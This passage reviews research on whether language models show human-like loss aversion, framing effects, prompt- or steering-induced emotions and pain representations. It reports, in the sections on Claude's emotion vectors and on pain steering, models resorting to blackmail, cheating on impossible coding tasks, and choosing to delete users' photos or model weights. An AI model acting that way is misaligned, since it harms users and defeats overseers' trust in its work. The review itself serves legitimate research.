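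People usually want more compensation for a longer wait, and a perfectly rational saver would too. Qwen3-4B required less for a six-month delay than for a one-week delay. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, whether or not it reasoned first, but most of the other models did not. Qwen3-4B's pattern is therefore neither a human bias nor rational, and the most likely explanation is that the model failed to weigh the delay against the money.

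### Prospect theory in stories

Payne argues in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* that prospect theory emerges in language models. This seems at first to contradict the finding of weak loss aversion. Payne gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 new scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each scenario described either an opportunity or a threat and offered a choice of a certain half point, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points. All three options had an expected value of half a point.

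The effect of the threat depended on the story. In a border dispute, the models chose the moderate gamble, matching the other side's forces, 75 per cent of the time under the threatening version and 32 per cent under the hopeful one. In a merger, the wording made almost no difference. In a career decision, the threat made the models more cautious. They took the safe job 87 per cent of the time when their industry was in decline and 42 per cent when they had a chance to advance.

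The largest effect came from a scenario about a championship game. With the scores level, the models played safe 89 per cent of the time. When their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, they chose the riskiest tactic 86 per cent of the time. But these are different situations rather than two descriptions of the same one, and a coach who is far behind has good reason to gamble. Even the riskiest tactic could prevent only two points, too few to win the game, so the models seem to have followed the logic of the story rather than the numbers in the options.

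None of these choices measures λ. The options within each scenario are either all gains or all protections against loss, so λ cancels out, as it does in the disease problem. Payne's results concern risk-taking under threat, and a model with a λ of 1 could show all of them.

Payne also presented the decision in mathematical notation, without a story. GPT-4o and o3 then called the options equal almost every time. In the answers Payne quotes, o3 assumes that value is proportional to points, which means the options must be equal. When the models had to pick one, they always picked the certain option, for both gains and losses. Such caution between equal options would also be consistent with the results from the urns and Marks and Vollberg's gambles. In a story, the details may determine the choice instead. Payne estimates that o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85 per cent of the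 time in the military scenarios, but the wording still influenced its choices.

Payne takes the variation between stories as evidence that the models had not simply memorised the rule that people gamble when they are losing. That seems right, because a memorised rule would not reverse in stories about careers. The results suggest that the models learned how people in particular situations tend to act, or at least how writers say they act.

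### Why is loss aversion weak?

A lack of feelings about losing may make loss aversion harder for models to acquire, but it can't explain why some models have it and others don't. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4.1 has a body, yet GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than people, while GPT-4.1's loss aversion was below neutral. Wang and colleagues also had the models and the people rate their happiness every two or three choices. The effects of wins, losses and surprises on those ratings did not differ detectably between any of the models and the people. Loss aversion therefore fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 while the reported reactions to outcomes stayed close to human.

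Training towards expected value fits the history better. Newer models in Wang and colleagues' study were less loss averse and chose more consistently, and most of the recent models in Marks and Vollberg's study followed expected value closely. Wang and colleagues had expected training on human feedback to make newer models more like people, but only one change fitted that expectation. A separate reluctance to gamble when only losses were at stake weakened to about the human level. Still, a chooser who maximises expected value has a λ of exactly 1, so this training would not by itself push GPT-4.1's λ below 1. The four models also differ in size, data and many other ways, and nobody has followed a single model through its training to see when its λ changes.

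Explicit reasoning clearly affects models' choices, though perhaps not loss aversion itself. It seems mainly to make the choices consistent enough for λ to be a meaningful measure. Tak and colleagues gave their models coin tosses with every combination of gains and losses from $5 to $14. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1, even though the prompt didn't tell them to maximise money. With reasoning off, the models did not become loss averse in the way humans are. Several became incoherent, and in some cases a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept the bet. GPT-4.1 had a low λ without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for a low λ.

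Finally, the models may look unusual only because they are compared with an exaggerated estimate of human loss aversion. The textbook λ of 2.25 comes from a 1992 study of 25 graduate students, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). Measured loss aversion also depends on the bets offered, and tends to appear when the gains range higher than the losses.

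Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated an experiment that had found loss aversion for small sums, and found it again with the original design. When they made the gains and losses the same size and put them in random order, the loss aversion for small amounts disappeared in five studies with 2,001 people, according to the summary in FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*. Tak and colleagues' coin tosses also used small sums and the same range for gains and losses, so people might also have shown a λ of about 1 on them.

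Marks and Vollberg's gambles, by contrast, mostly had gains larger than the losses, but a prompt containing only one gamble doesn't show this. When Kimi received all the gambles together, its λ rose from 1.07 to 1.28, the direction expected if the range of amounts affects models as it does people. GPT-5-nano's λ stayed at about 1.01, so this is only weak evidence of such an effect.

However, weak loss aversion in people can't explain the whole difference between people and models. Wang and colleagues gave both essentially the same game, and GPT-4.1 was still significantly less loss averse than the people.

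The most useful missing result is a measurement of λ for a base model. Researchers could give people, a base model, and versions of that model saved at each stage of post-training the same gambles, first with equal ranges of gains and losses and then with unequal ones. They would need to show the base model a few unrelated choices first so that it answered in the right format. If the base model were as loss averse as the people and the later versions were not, then the model would have learned the bias from text and lost it in post-training. If the base model's λ were already near 1 on gambles that make people loss averse, then the trace of loss aversion in text would be too weak or too inconsistent to learn, as the sorting predicts.

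## Emotions induced by a prompt

Psychologists use the term "incidental emotions" for feelings unrelated to the decision being made, such as the lingering fear of a driver who invests her savings just after escaping a crash. These emotions test affective bias more cleanly than feelings caused by the decision itself, such as the fear of losing a coin toss, because an unrelated feeling gives no reason to change the decision. The prediction was that moods would have little or no effect on a text-trained model's attitude to risk.

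### How experimenters change a person's mood

*How does this make you feel?* (Zhang, Yu and Barrett, 2014) compared four common procedures for inducing emotion in 38 students. The students wrote about their funniest or angriest experience while music played, imagined a scene from a recorded script, watched images set to music, and posed emotions with their faces, bodies and voices. They rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt before and after each procedure. All four worked, and images with music worked best for unpleasant feelings. The students also did neutral versions, such as imagining a walk down a street, with the same instructions as the emotional ones.

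The matching instructions matter because people may report a mood only if they guess that the experimenter wants it. Critics have raised this objection especially against procedures in which people read sentences about themselves, such as "I feel worthless". Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, showed 445 people a film clip and then played them music. Some read such sentences during the music, while others closed their eyes. Reported happiness and sadness rose by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with the neutral conditions, but the sentences had no significant advantage over closed eyes. The sentences may have added little to the film, the music and the instruction to get into the mood.

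Successfully inducing an emotion may not change what people decide. Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, used film clips to make 7,000 participants calm, happy, frightened, sad or angry, and then had them take risks with real money. The clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but the researchers found no effect on risk-taking. However, a 2020 meta-analysis linked fear to less risk-taking, and *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters and colleagues, 2025) found that emotions carried over to choices about risk, though only in men. The human effect that a model might inherit is therefore uncertain and may be close to zero.

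Language model researchers have adapted the procedures that rely on words. Some ask the model to imagine and describe a scene, some put a traumatic story before the task, and some tell the model to feel afraid. These methods differ in how obvious they make the experimenter's aim.

### Anxious texts and anxiety questionnaires

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models a questionnaire that psychiatrists use to measure anxiety. It has 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", each with four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always". Six models answered too inconsistently when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the statements, so the researchers kept only the other six, which included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

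The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 100 words on something that made them anxious or, as a control, on a fact they knew. When the researchers put one of these texts before each statement, all six models reported more anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Compared with no text, the anxious texts raised the scores of only four models. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon, were the ones whose developers had not trained them on human ratings. Both averaged above 3 out of 4 without a text and stayed above 3 after the anxious texts. The difference between their scores after anxious and neutral texts seems to come from the neutral texts, which lowered their scores.

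To test for an effect on behaviour, Coda-Forno and colleagues used ambiguous questions about age, gender, nationality, social class and race. One describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. They also varied the level of anxiety in the prompt by asking for texts about things that made the writer "a little", "moderately" or "very" anxious.

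Texts that led to higher anxiety scores also led to more biased answers, but the relation was weak, and neutral texts increased bias too. In a regression that held the anxiety score constant, the odds of a biased answer were about 1.9 times as high with an anxious text as with no text, and about 2.0 times as high with a neutral text. Much of the increase in bias therefore came from having any text before the question.

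It's also unclear whether the models stereotyped more. The benchmark counts an answer as biased if it names either person, so a model that picked the grandson would score as badly as one that picked the grandfather. The anxious texts may only have made the models more willing to guess.

GPT-4 and Claude-1 showed no positive relation between anxiety scores and bias. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data accidentally included the benchmark. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect the same of Claude-1, so contamination may have hidden an effect in both models.

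*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calming text could reverse the rise in reported anxiety. GPT-4 answered a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, on which 45 or more indicates high anxiety in people. It scored 30.8 with no text beforehand. After first-person traumatic stories of about 300 words, its average rose to 67.8. The story of a car accident had the smallest effect (61.6) and a military story the largest (77.2).

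When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average anxiety score fell to 44.4, still well above its starting level. An exercise that GPT-4 had written for chatbots lowered the score to 35.6, while one about a winter landscape lowered it only to 54. Neutral texts raised anxiety less than the stories and reduced it less than the exercises.

Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and don't suggest that GPT-4 felt anything. They suggest that relaxation texts could reduce bias, but they measured only questionnaire scores. GPT-4 could produce the whole pattern by answering as the narrator of the story. A good reader would know that someone who has just described an ambush would agree with "I am tense". The scores show that a model has picked up the emotion in a text, but researchers need an unrelated task to test whether the emotion affects anything else.

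### Fear by instruction and fear by steering

Tak and colleagues tested such tasks, mainly on the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B. They induced emotions either by prompting the model with a persona or scene that told it to simulate a feeling, or by steering it. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so the prompt can stay exactly the same.

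In one task, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $100. Tak and colleagues described its choices with the formula

probability of gambling = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(τΔ + b))

Here Δ is the gamble's expected value minus the sure sum, which is $5 in this example. The number τ measures how strongly the model responds to that difference, and b measures its general leaning towards gambling. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B almost always gambled when Δ was positive and almost never did otherwise.

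Suppose τ is 2. If b is 0, the model gambles half the time when the two options are worth the same. If fear lowers b to −4, the gamble has to be worth $2 more than the sure sum before the model takes it half the time. The model would then be cautious but would still take the $100 gamble almost every time. Fear could instead lower τ, so that the model's choices depend less on how good the gamble is.

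Steering towards fear had roughly this kind of graded effect. The model gambled less, but it was still more likely to accept a better gamble. When prompted for fear, even mild fear, the model stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds. When prompted for anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum.

Coin tosses that set a gain against a loss gave a similar result. With prompted fear, the model refused every toss, so its λ can't be estimated. A model that refuses to risk $5 to win $14, for example, could have any λ above 2.8. Steered fear instead made the model require an extra sum before it would risk any loss, which Tak and colleagues compare to an entry fee.

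In other tasks, induced emotions often shifted choices in the direction psychologists have reported in people. Anger led to harsher punishments, sadness and disgust led to more refusals of unfair offers, and sadness led to larger gifts. In people, anger is also thought to reduce support for welfare recipients, while sadness increases it. Prompting produced neither effect, and steering toward either emotion increased support. Steering usually had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting.

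With either method, neither anger nor sadness had a reliable effect on the model's stereotyping. The model read balanced evidence about whether someone had broken a rule, along with a detail about the person's role or social group that pointed towards one verdict. This is a fairer test of stereotyping than the Uber question, because the detail pointed in a known direction. Experiments on people suggest that anger increases reliance on such details and sadness reduces it.

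Tak and colleagues suggest that the model showed no effect because it always reasoned before answering. If anger makes people stereotype by discouraging careful thought, a model that has to think carefully every time would be protected. Limiting the length of its reasoning would test this explanation.

### Reasoning about an emotion

The two methods also changed how the model reasoned. Tak and colleagues call the prompted model's reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the steered model's "emotional thinking". In their illustration, the prompted model calmly works out that the gamble is worth more, then adds, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". The steered model writes that the sky is dark and that it is shaking, and also refuses the gamble.

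They compare this contrast to two theories of how people understand each other. One is that we apply general rules, such as "frightened people avoid risk". The other is that we put ourselves in a similar state and see what we would do. A prompted model seems to apply a rule. That would explain why its fear was all or nothing, since a rule against gambling when afraid has no exception for a very good gamble.

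The emotional tone of the steered model's reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. Tak and colleagues chose the steering direction because it encodes an emotion, so adding it would make fearful words more likely even if it did nothing else. The model's choices are more informative. It became more cautious but still distinguished good gambles from bad ones, as a nervous person usually does.

### An emotion that nobody names

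In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) induced emotions less obviously. They had a model write a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, then put the scene into the conversation as if the model were describing its own experience. Six models then rated the scenes for pleasantness and arousal. Their ratings roughly matched human ones, but two could not clearly separate anger from sadness, so the main experiment used the other four.

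These models played the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Bechara and colleagues gave to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, learning only from the gains and penalties after each draw.

| Deck | Gain on each draw | Penalties | Result in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent and smaller | Loses money |
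| B | $100 | Rare and larger | Loses money |
| C | $50 | Frequent and smaller | Makes money |
| D | $50 | Rare and larger | Makes money |

The score is the number of draws from the good decks, C and D, minus the number from A and B. A player who makes 14 of 20 draws from the good decks scores 8. In a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues, happy people improved sharply early in the game, while sad people improved more gradually.

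Ho and colleagues ran each model in three settings. In the simplest, the prompt listed all earlier results. In another, the model also wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and in the third, it kept notes on its strategy. The note-taking version learned about as fast as human players. Each setting had 18 runs, each with a different random seed.

The four emotions had no stable average effect. Most comparisons with the neutral condition were not statistically significant, and the variation between runs was larger than any effect of emotion. This agrees with the prediction for affective biases, but with 18 runs per group, a standard test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 30% of the time.

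Anger had some effects, which depended on the model and the set-up. When the note-taking version of gpt-oss-20b had mostly chosen the losing decks in the first 20 draws, it switched to the good decks less in the next 20 in the anger condition than in the neutral one. Ho and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties. The other models showed no significant effect of this kind.

In the simplest set-up, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 draws earlier, but it made gpt-oss-20b explore more and settle later. The Qwen result is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.0003), even allowing for the many comparisons. But a simple rule that angry players are stubborn can't explain the effect, because it reversed between models. The changes in exploration also didn't consistently improve or worsen scores.

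### When the emotion belongs to someone else

The emotion in a prompt often belongs to the user or to someone the user describes. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behaviour. They added an emotion to each one. For example, a person bought a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the actions were on a scale from 1 to 7.

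Pleasant emotions raised most models' ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them, but the size of the effect varied. Qwen3-8B's ratings rose by 1.21 points after pleasant emotions and fell by 1.15 after unpleasant ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. But four people who rated 100 of the situations gave slightly higher ratings on average after either kind of emotion. With only four raters, this is weak evidence about people in general.

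Some emotions did not fit the pattern. Remorse raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, and relief lowered them. If reading about an unpleasant feeling simply put the model in a worse mood, remorse should have lowered the ratings. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models treated remorse as a sign that the person recognised a wrong, and relief as a sign that the person had expected trouble. On that explanation, the models used the emotion as information about the person, which may be sensible, since many people also judge a remorseful person less harshly.

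Saim and Jiang found clearer errors with another dataset, in which the same claim appears in reasonable and unreasonable versions. For example, it is reasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend on an anniversary, but not because his brother has died. They added the same emotion to every version, so it gave no reason to rank the versions differently. But adding an unpleasant emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 3 per cent. A few reversals would probably occur even if a model rated the same claims twice without the emotion.

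A user's emotion can also be a good reason for a different answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared chatbots' advice to patients who had an unruptured brain aneurysm and feared either that it would burst or that treatment would harm them. When the patient feared a rupture, Gemini 3 Pro opened with an expression of empathy in 85 per cent of its answers, compared with 40 per cent when the patient feared treatment. It also gave its recommendation at the start less often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cited medical guidelines more often when the patient feared a rupture. A doctor might make the same adjustments without becoming frightened, so changes like these are not evidence of a mood in the model.

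### What could produce an effect

A model that avoids risk after a frightening prompt may be following an implied instruction. This most naturally explains the prompted fear in Tak and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt told the model to simulate the feeling. If so, a weaker hint might have a weaker effect, which would fit the lack of an average effect in Ho and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

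The model may instead be applying folk psychology, the everyday beliefs about what emotions do to people. A model that had learned these beliefs from fiction could use them to continue a story about a frightened character without being asked to act afraid. The beliefs may be wrong. Dong and colleagues' frightened participants took about as many risks as everyone else, while the model prompted to feel fear took none. The participants watched a frightening film and the model was only told to feel fear, but a difference that large still makes it doubtful that the model had copied people's actual behaviour.

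A third possibility is that the text puts the model in an internal state that works like a mood and influences later tasks, including unrelated ones. Steering experiments can show that such a state would affect decisions if a prompt produced it.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tests the effect of fear on a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes and marks the unsafe ones red. Zhou found a direction for fear using emotional photographs that showed no structural damage, and added it while the model assessed 65 buildings. The share of unsafe buildings that the model marked red rose from 27 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the direction reduced the share to zero. A random direction of the same size and a direction for happiness had no significant effect.

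Zhou's statistics imply that after the fear prompt, the model also marked red about ten of the 28 buildings that did not deserve it, compared with none before. It became more likely to call a building unsafe and slightly worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones, as one might expect of a nervous inspector.

Since the prompt never mentioned fear, the model can't have been following an instruction to show it. But frightening photographs tend to show danger, so the direction may represent danger as much as fear. Adding it would then make a cracked wall look more threatening even if the model had nothing like a mood. Consistent with this, most of the effect arose while the model was turning the photographs into a written description. A direction for anger or disgust would be a useful control, since those emotions are also unpleasant but have less to do with danger.

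### Controls that would tell these explanations apart

One control is to keep the emotional text but make it plainly about someone else. For example, a model could proofread a stranger's account of a shipwreck and then choose between gambles for its user. The model would have no instruction to act afraid, and the stranger wouldn't be the one choosing. If the model still became more cautious, a change of state would be a better explanation than obedience or role-play. Saim and Jiang's experiment lacks this control, because the person with the emotion was also the person the model had to judge.

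The neutral comparison text needs as much care as the emotional one. Coda-Forno and colleagues used neutral texts that stated facts and anxious texts that described personal experiences, so the two differed in more than emotion. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues addressed a similar problem in research on people by writing dull sentences about the self, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else". For example, a shipwreck story could be paired with one about an uneventful ferry crossing, with the same narrator and length.

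Telling the model to ignore the story would be less useful. That instruction should remove an effect that comes from obedience, but it could also remove a mood-like effect, since Tak and colleagues note that moods influence people less when they know where the mood came from.

A better control is a task where the emotion's effect is not common knowledge. Most people would guess that fear reduces gambling, so a model could reproduce that effect from folk psychology alone. But a 2016 experiment by Baillon and colleagues reported that sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds, which few would guess. A model that only imitates the popular notion of a sad person should miss this effect or get its direction wrong. A model with an internal state that works as sadness does in people might still show it.

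Tak and colleagues' experiment with the two urns happens to include this test. When they prompted Qwen3-4B to be sad, it chose the urn with known odds slightly more often, the opposite of the human result. When they steered it towards sadness, it chose that urn less often, as people do, especially when the prize was large. This would be expected if prompting draws on folk psychology and steering changes something more like a state. But this is one task on one small model. On welfare, where the human pattern is also not obvious, steering towards anger did not reproduce the human effect. Researchers could test this properly by first asking ordinary people how they think each emotion affects each task, then using the tasks for which most of them guess wrong.

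## Emotion and bodily states represented inside the model

Fear makes a driver brake early and avoid overtaking. These effects can be described separately from how fear feels, so a system without feelings or a body could in principle have an internal state with the same effects. Tak and colleagues' steering experiment suggested that a small model might have such a state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for one in much more detail in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under an emotion and is produced partly by internal representations of that emotion. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

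### Finding the vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The researchers told Claude never to use the word or a synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

The researchers then fed the stories back to Claude and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The result is that emotion's vector, a direction in the model's activations. They also removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

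To check the emotion vectors, researchers wrote messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps. In another, someone is trying to break into the user's home and the user's phone is almost dead. Just before Claude replied, its activations tended to match the vector for the expected emotion.

This check is easier to pass than it looks. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a similar task with ordinary word vectors, which don't reflect word order or context. Another researcher had produced the stories using the same instructions for 12 emotions. Averaging the vectors of a story's words identified its emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A story about a desperate man may not use the word "desperate", but it will mention things such as arrest, unemployment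 and a wife who has left.

Another check is harder to explain by word associations. A user said "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the dose varied. As it rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a related test, the user felt great and wanted more of the drug, but the "terrified" vector was still more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The vector evidently responded to the danger, not the user's cheerful mood.

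### Bliss, hostility and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

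To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers added one to Claude's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard chess rating formula, an activity that Claude had chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effects of adding the vectors closely followed the original correlations.

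This shows that the vectors influence choices, but not that they work like moods. The researchers steered only the words that described an activity, so the "blissful" vector may have made formatting tables seem blissful without putting Claude in anything like a good mood. To test for a mood, researchers would have to steer Claude equally on both options, or before an unrelated task.

In other tests, steering an early version of Claude towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. Steering towards desperation also made Claude cheat more often on impossible programming tasks. Steering towards calm reduced both blackmail and cheating.

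### Where the vectors come from

Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors come mainly from pretraining, because tracking how a writer or character feels helps a model predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to play an assistant. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, including how they react emotionally. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

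The evidence fits this account. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, and their activity is broadly similar in the base and finished models. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active. But the account doesn't identify which texts the model learned these emotions from. Anthropic suggests adding more examples of resilience and composure to the pretraining text. Comparing models trained with and without these examples would be a good test.

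If the account is right, Claude learned 171 emotion concepts, and some of the behaviour that goes with them, from its training text. That would undermine the sorting's premise that emotions leave only a weak or irregular trace in text.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude experiences emotions, and they found no lasting neural state that belongs to the assistant. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. People's emotions last longer, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

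The researchers looked for a lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which each speaker had a specified emotion. When a speaker hid the emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76 per cent of cases. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state may also be unnecessary, because attention lets a model work out the emotion again from earlier text.

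### A concept of fear or the model's own fear?

A model needs a concept of fear to write about a frightened character, but it can have that concept without being afraid. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that steering can't settle whether a model has an emotion, because amplifying a concept the model uses to predict text will naturally change the text. Steering a model towards the concept of rain, for example, might make it recommend an umbrella without making it experience rain.

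Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that Claude's emotion vectors could be closer to beliefs about how someone feels than to feelings. The model uses the same vectors for every speaker, which would make sense if they represented the emotion of whoever was talking. Williams allows that people's brains probably also process their own and others' emotions in partly the same way, so a distinction between self and others could lie elsewhere in the model.

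Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a model acts by playing the assistant, so its representations of that character matter even if they only simulate a character. This is a good reason to take the vectors seriously when predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that the fear belongs to the model rather than the character.

Zare wants evidence of a state that follows the system's own history and condition. In a robot, for example, a falling battery charge could change what the robot notices and does without any text describing the battery. The robot couldn't ignore an empty battery the way a model can ignore or contradict a sentence about low power.

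Williams suggests testing models for the effects that moods have on thinking in people and other animals. A bad mood draws attention to threats, brings back bad memories, makes ambiguous signs look worse and increases sensitivity to losses. None of the three studies that Williams reviews, including the one on Claude, tested for these effects. Two experiments described earlier come close to doing so. Steering towards fear made Qwen3-4B require extra money before risking a loss, and made another model classify more buildings as unsafe, though the direction used in the second experiment may have represented danger rather than fear. Williams also proposes looking for attempts to change the state itself, as when a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

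The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set a similar standard in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for the whole episode, and they would want to see comparable changes in how a model processes information. They say that Claude shows none, partly because each step of its computation has a fixed structure. This claim goes beyond the evidence. What a model attends to depends on the text, and a reasoning model can vary how much it writes before it answers, so researchers could measure whether fear changes either.

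A model that refuses good bets out of fear is biased whether or not the fear is its own. If the fear is its own, it should also affect unrelated tasks, whereas a concept of fear should matter mainly when the model is writing as, or about, someone frightened.

### Pain

Researchers have examined pain more closely than any other bodily state in models, although they define it broadly. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, moral conflict and repeated failure with sentences about fear, anger, painless sensations and neutral events. They found a direction that separated pain from the rest in all 25 models they tested. It was about as clear in base models as in post-trained ones, which suggests it comes from pretraining.

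Unlike Claude's emotion vectors, this direction seemed to distinguish the model from others. It was more active than average when a user insulted or manipulated the model (+0.43 standard deviations) and less active when the user was suffering (−0.60). When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", its activity fell. However, they measured this activity just before the model replied, so the direction could represent the pain of whoever speaks next. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found the difference between self and other only in some early and middle layers of three models, and found contrary results in late layers.

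The direction seems closer to shame or rejection than to physical pain. Conversations about a user's migraine or broken arm produced the lowest activity of the 21 kinds that Tagliabue and colleagues tested. Models steered towards pain called themselves worthless or failures and hardly ever mentioned bodily pain. Ferrara found no words for physical pain in 160 completions.

Steering models towards pain had a large effect on their choices. Tagliabue and colleagues trained three Qwen models not to deny having feelings, then steered them towards pain and offered them buttons. The larger models chose buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. Ferrara gave one of these models a choice between deleting the photos and turning on a desk lamp. The model chose to delete the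 photos in at least 80 per cent of trials when steered towards pain, and in at most 29 per cent when steered towards sadness.

Pain can make people take more risks and favour immediate relief over later rewards. But the steered models chose the harmful buttons even when these offered no relief, and Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly made the models less likely to avoid harm. General confusion probably wasn't the cause, at least in the 32-billion-parameter model, because its accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69 per cent. Alternatively, a model steered into describing itself as a bad person may then choose as a bad person would.

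Researchers have to measure a model's judgments to find out whether a bodily state affects it, because asking the models about their state would have missed these effects. When Ferrara asked the same 32-billion-parameter model whether anything had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the models' activations.

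### Hunger, fatigue and intoxication

Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort as well, since people write about them. They chose to study emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or concern, but rarely express bodily states outside role-play. There are exceptions, as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

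Most of the available work on bodily states involves asking models to role-play them. *LLMs on Drugs* (2025) gave one model personas under the influence of various substances and tested each persona on 100 multiple-choice questions. The alcohol persona lowered the model's accuracy, but the cannabis persona did not. The paper suggests that reminding the model about the answer format might shrink the alcohol effect, so some of the errors may have been formatting failures. *Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models* (2025) wrote hunger and tiredness into a character's short-term memory to influence the character's decisions. Following such instructions shows that a model knows how drunk or hungry people are supposed to behave, but not necessarily that it has such states itself.

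There seems to be no good test of whether hunger or fatigue affects a model's judgment when nobody has asked it to act hungry or tired. The closest experiment on fatigue, in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), steered with a single vector that combined weariness with distress, frustration and dread, so it can't show what weariness does alone. A separate test should be feasible, because the 171 words that Sofroniew and colleagues used include "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out". Researchers could steer a model with the vectors for those words while it marked essays or chose between gambles. Because they would be supplying the state themselves, they would still need to find out whether anything in ordinary use activates it.

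Some model behaviour could be mistaken for fatigue. Zare cites a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, in which the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. The length of the text is a simpler explanation than anything like tiredness. A pause wouldn't restore the model the way rest restores a tired person, because the text would be just as long afterwards.

A shortage of tokens is a closer parallel to a bodily need, because it limits what a model can do. In one long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, and its "desperate" vector became more active. This is a single example, which the researchers found by looking for high activity, and Claude was responding to information about its budget. Still, researchers could follow it up by having a model make the same unrelated judgment with plenty of tokens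 left and with few left, keeping both budgets large enough for the task.

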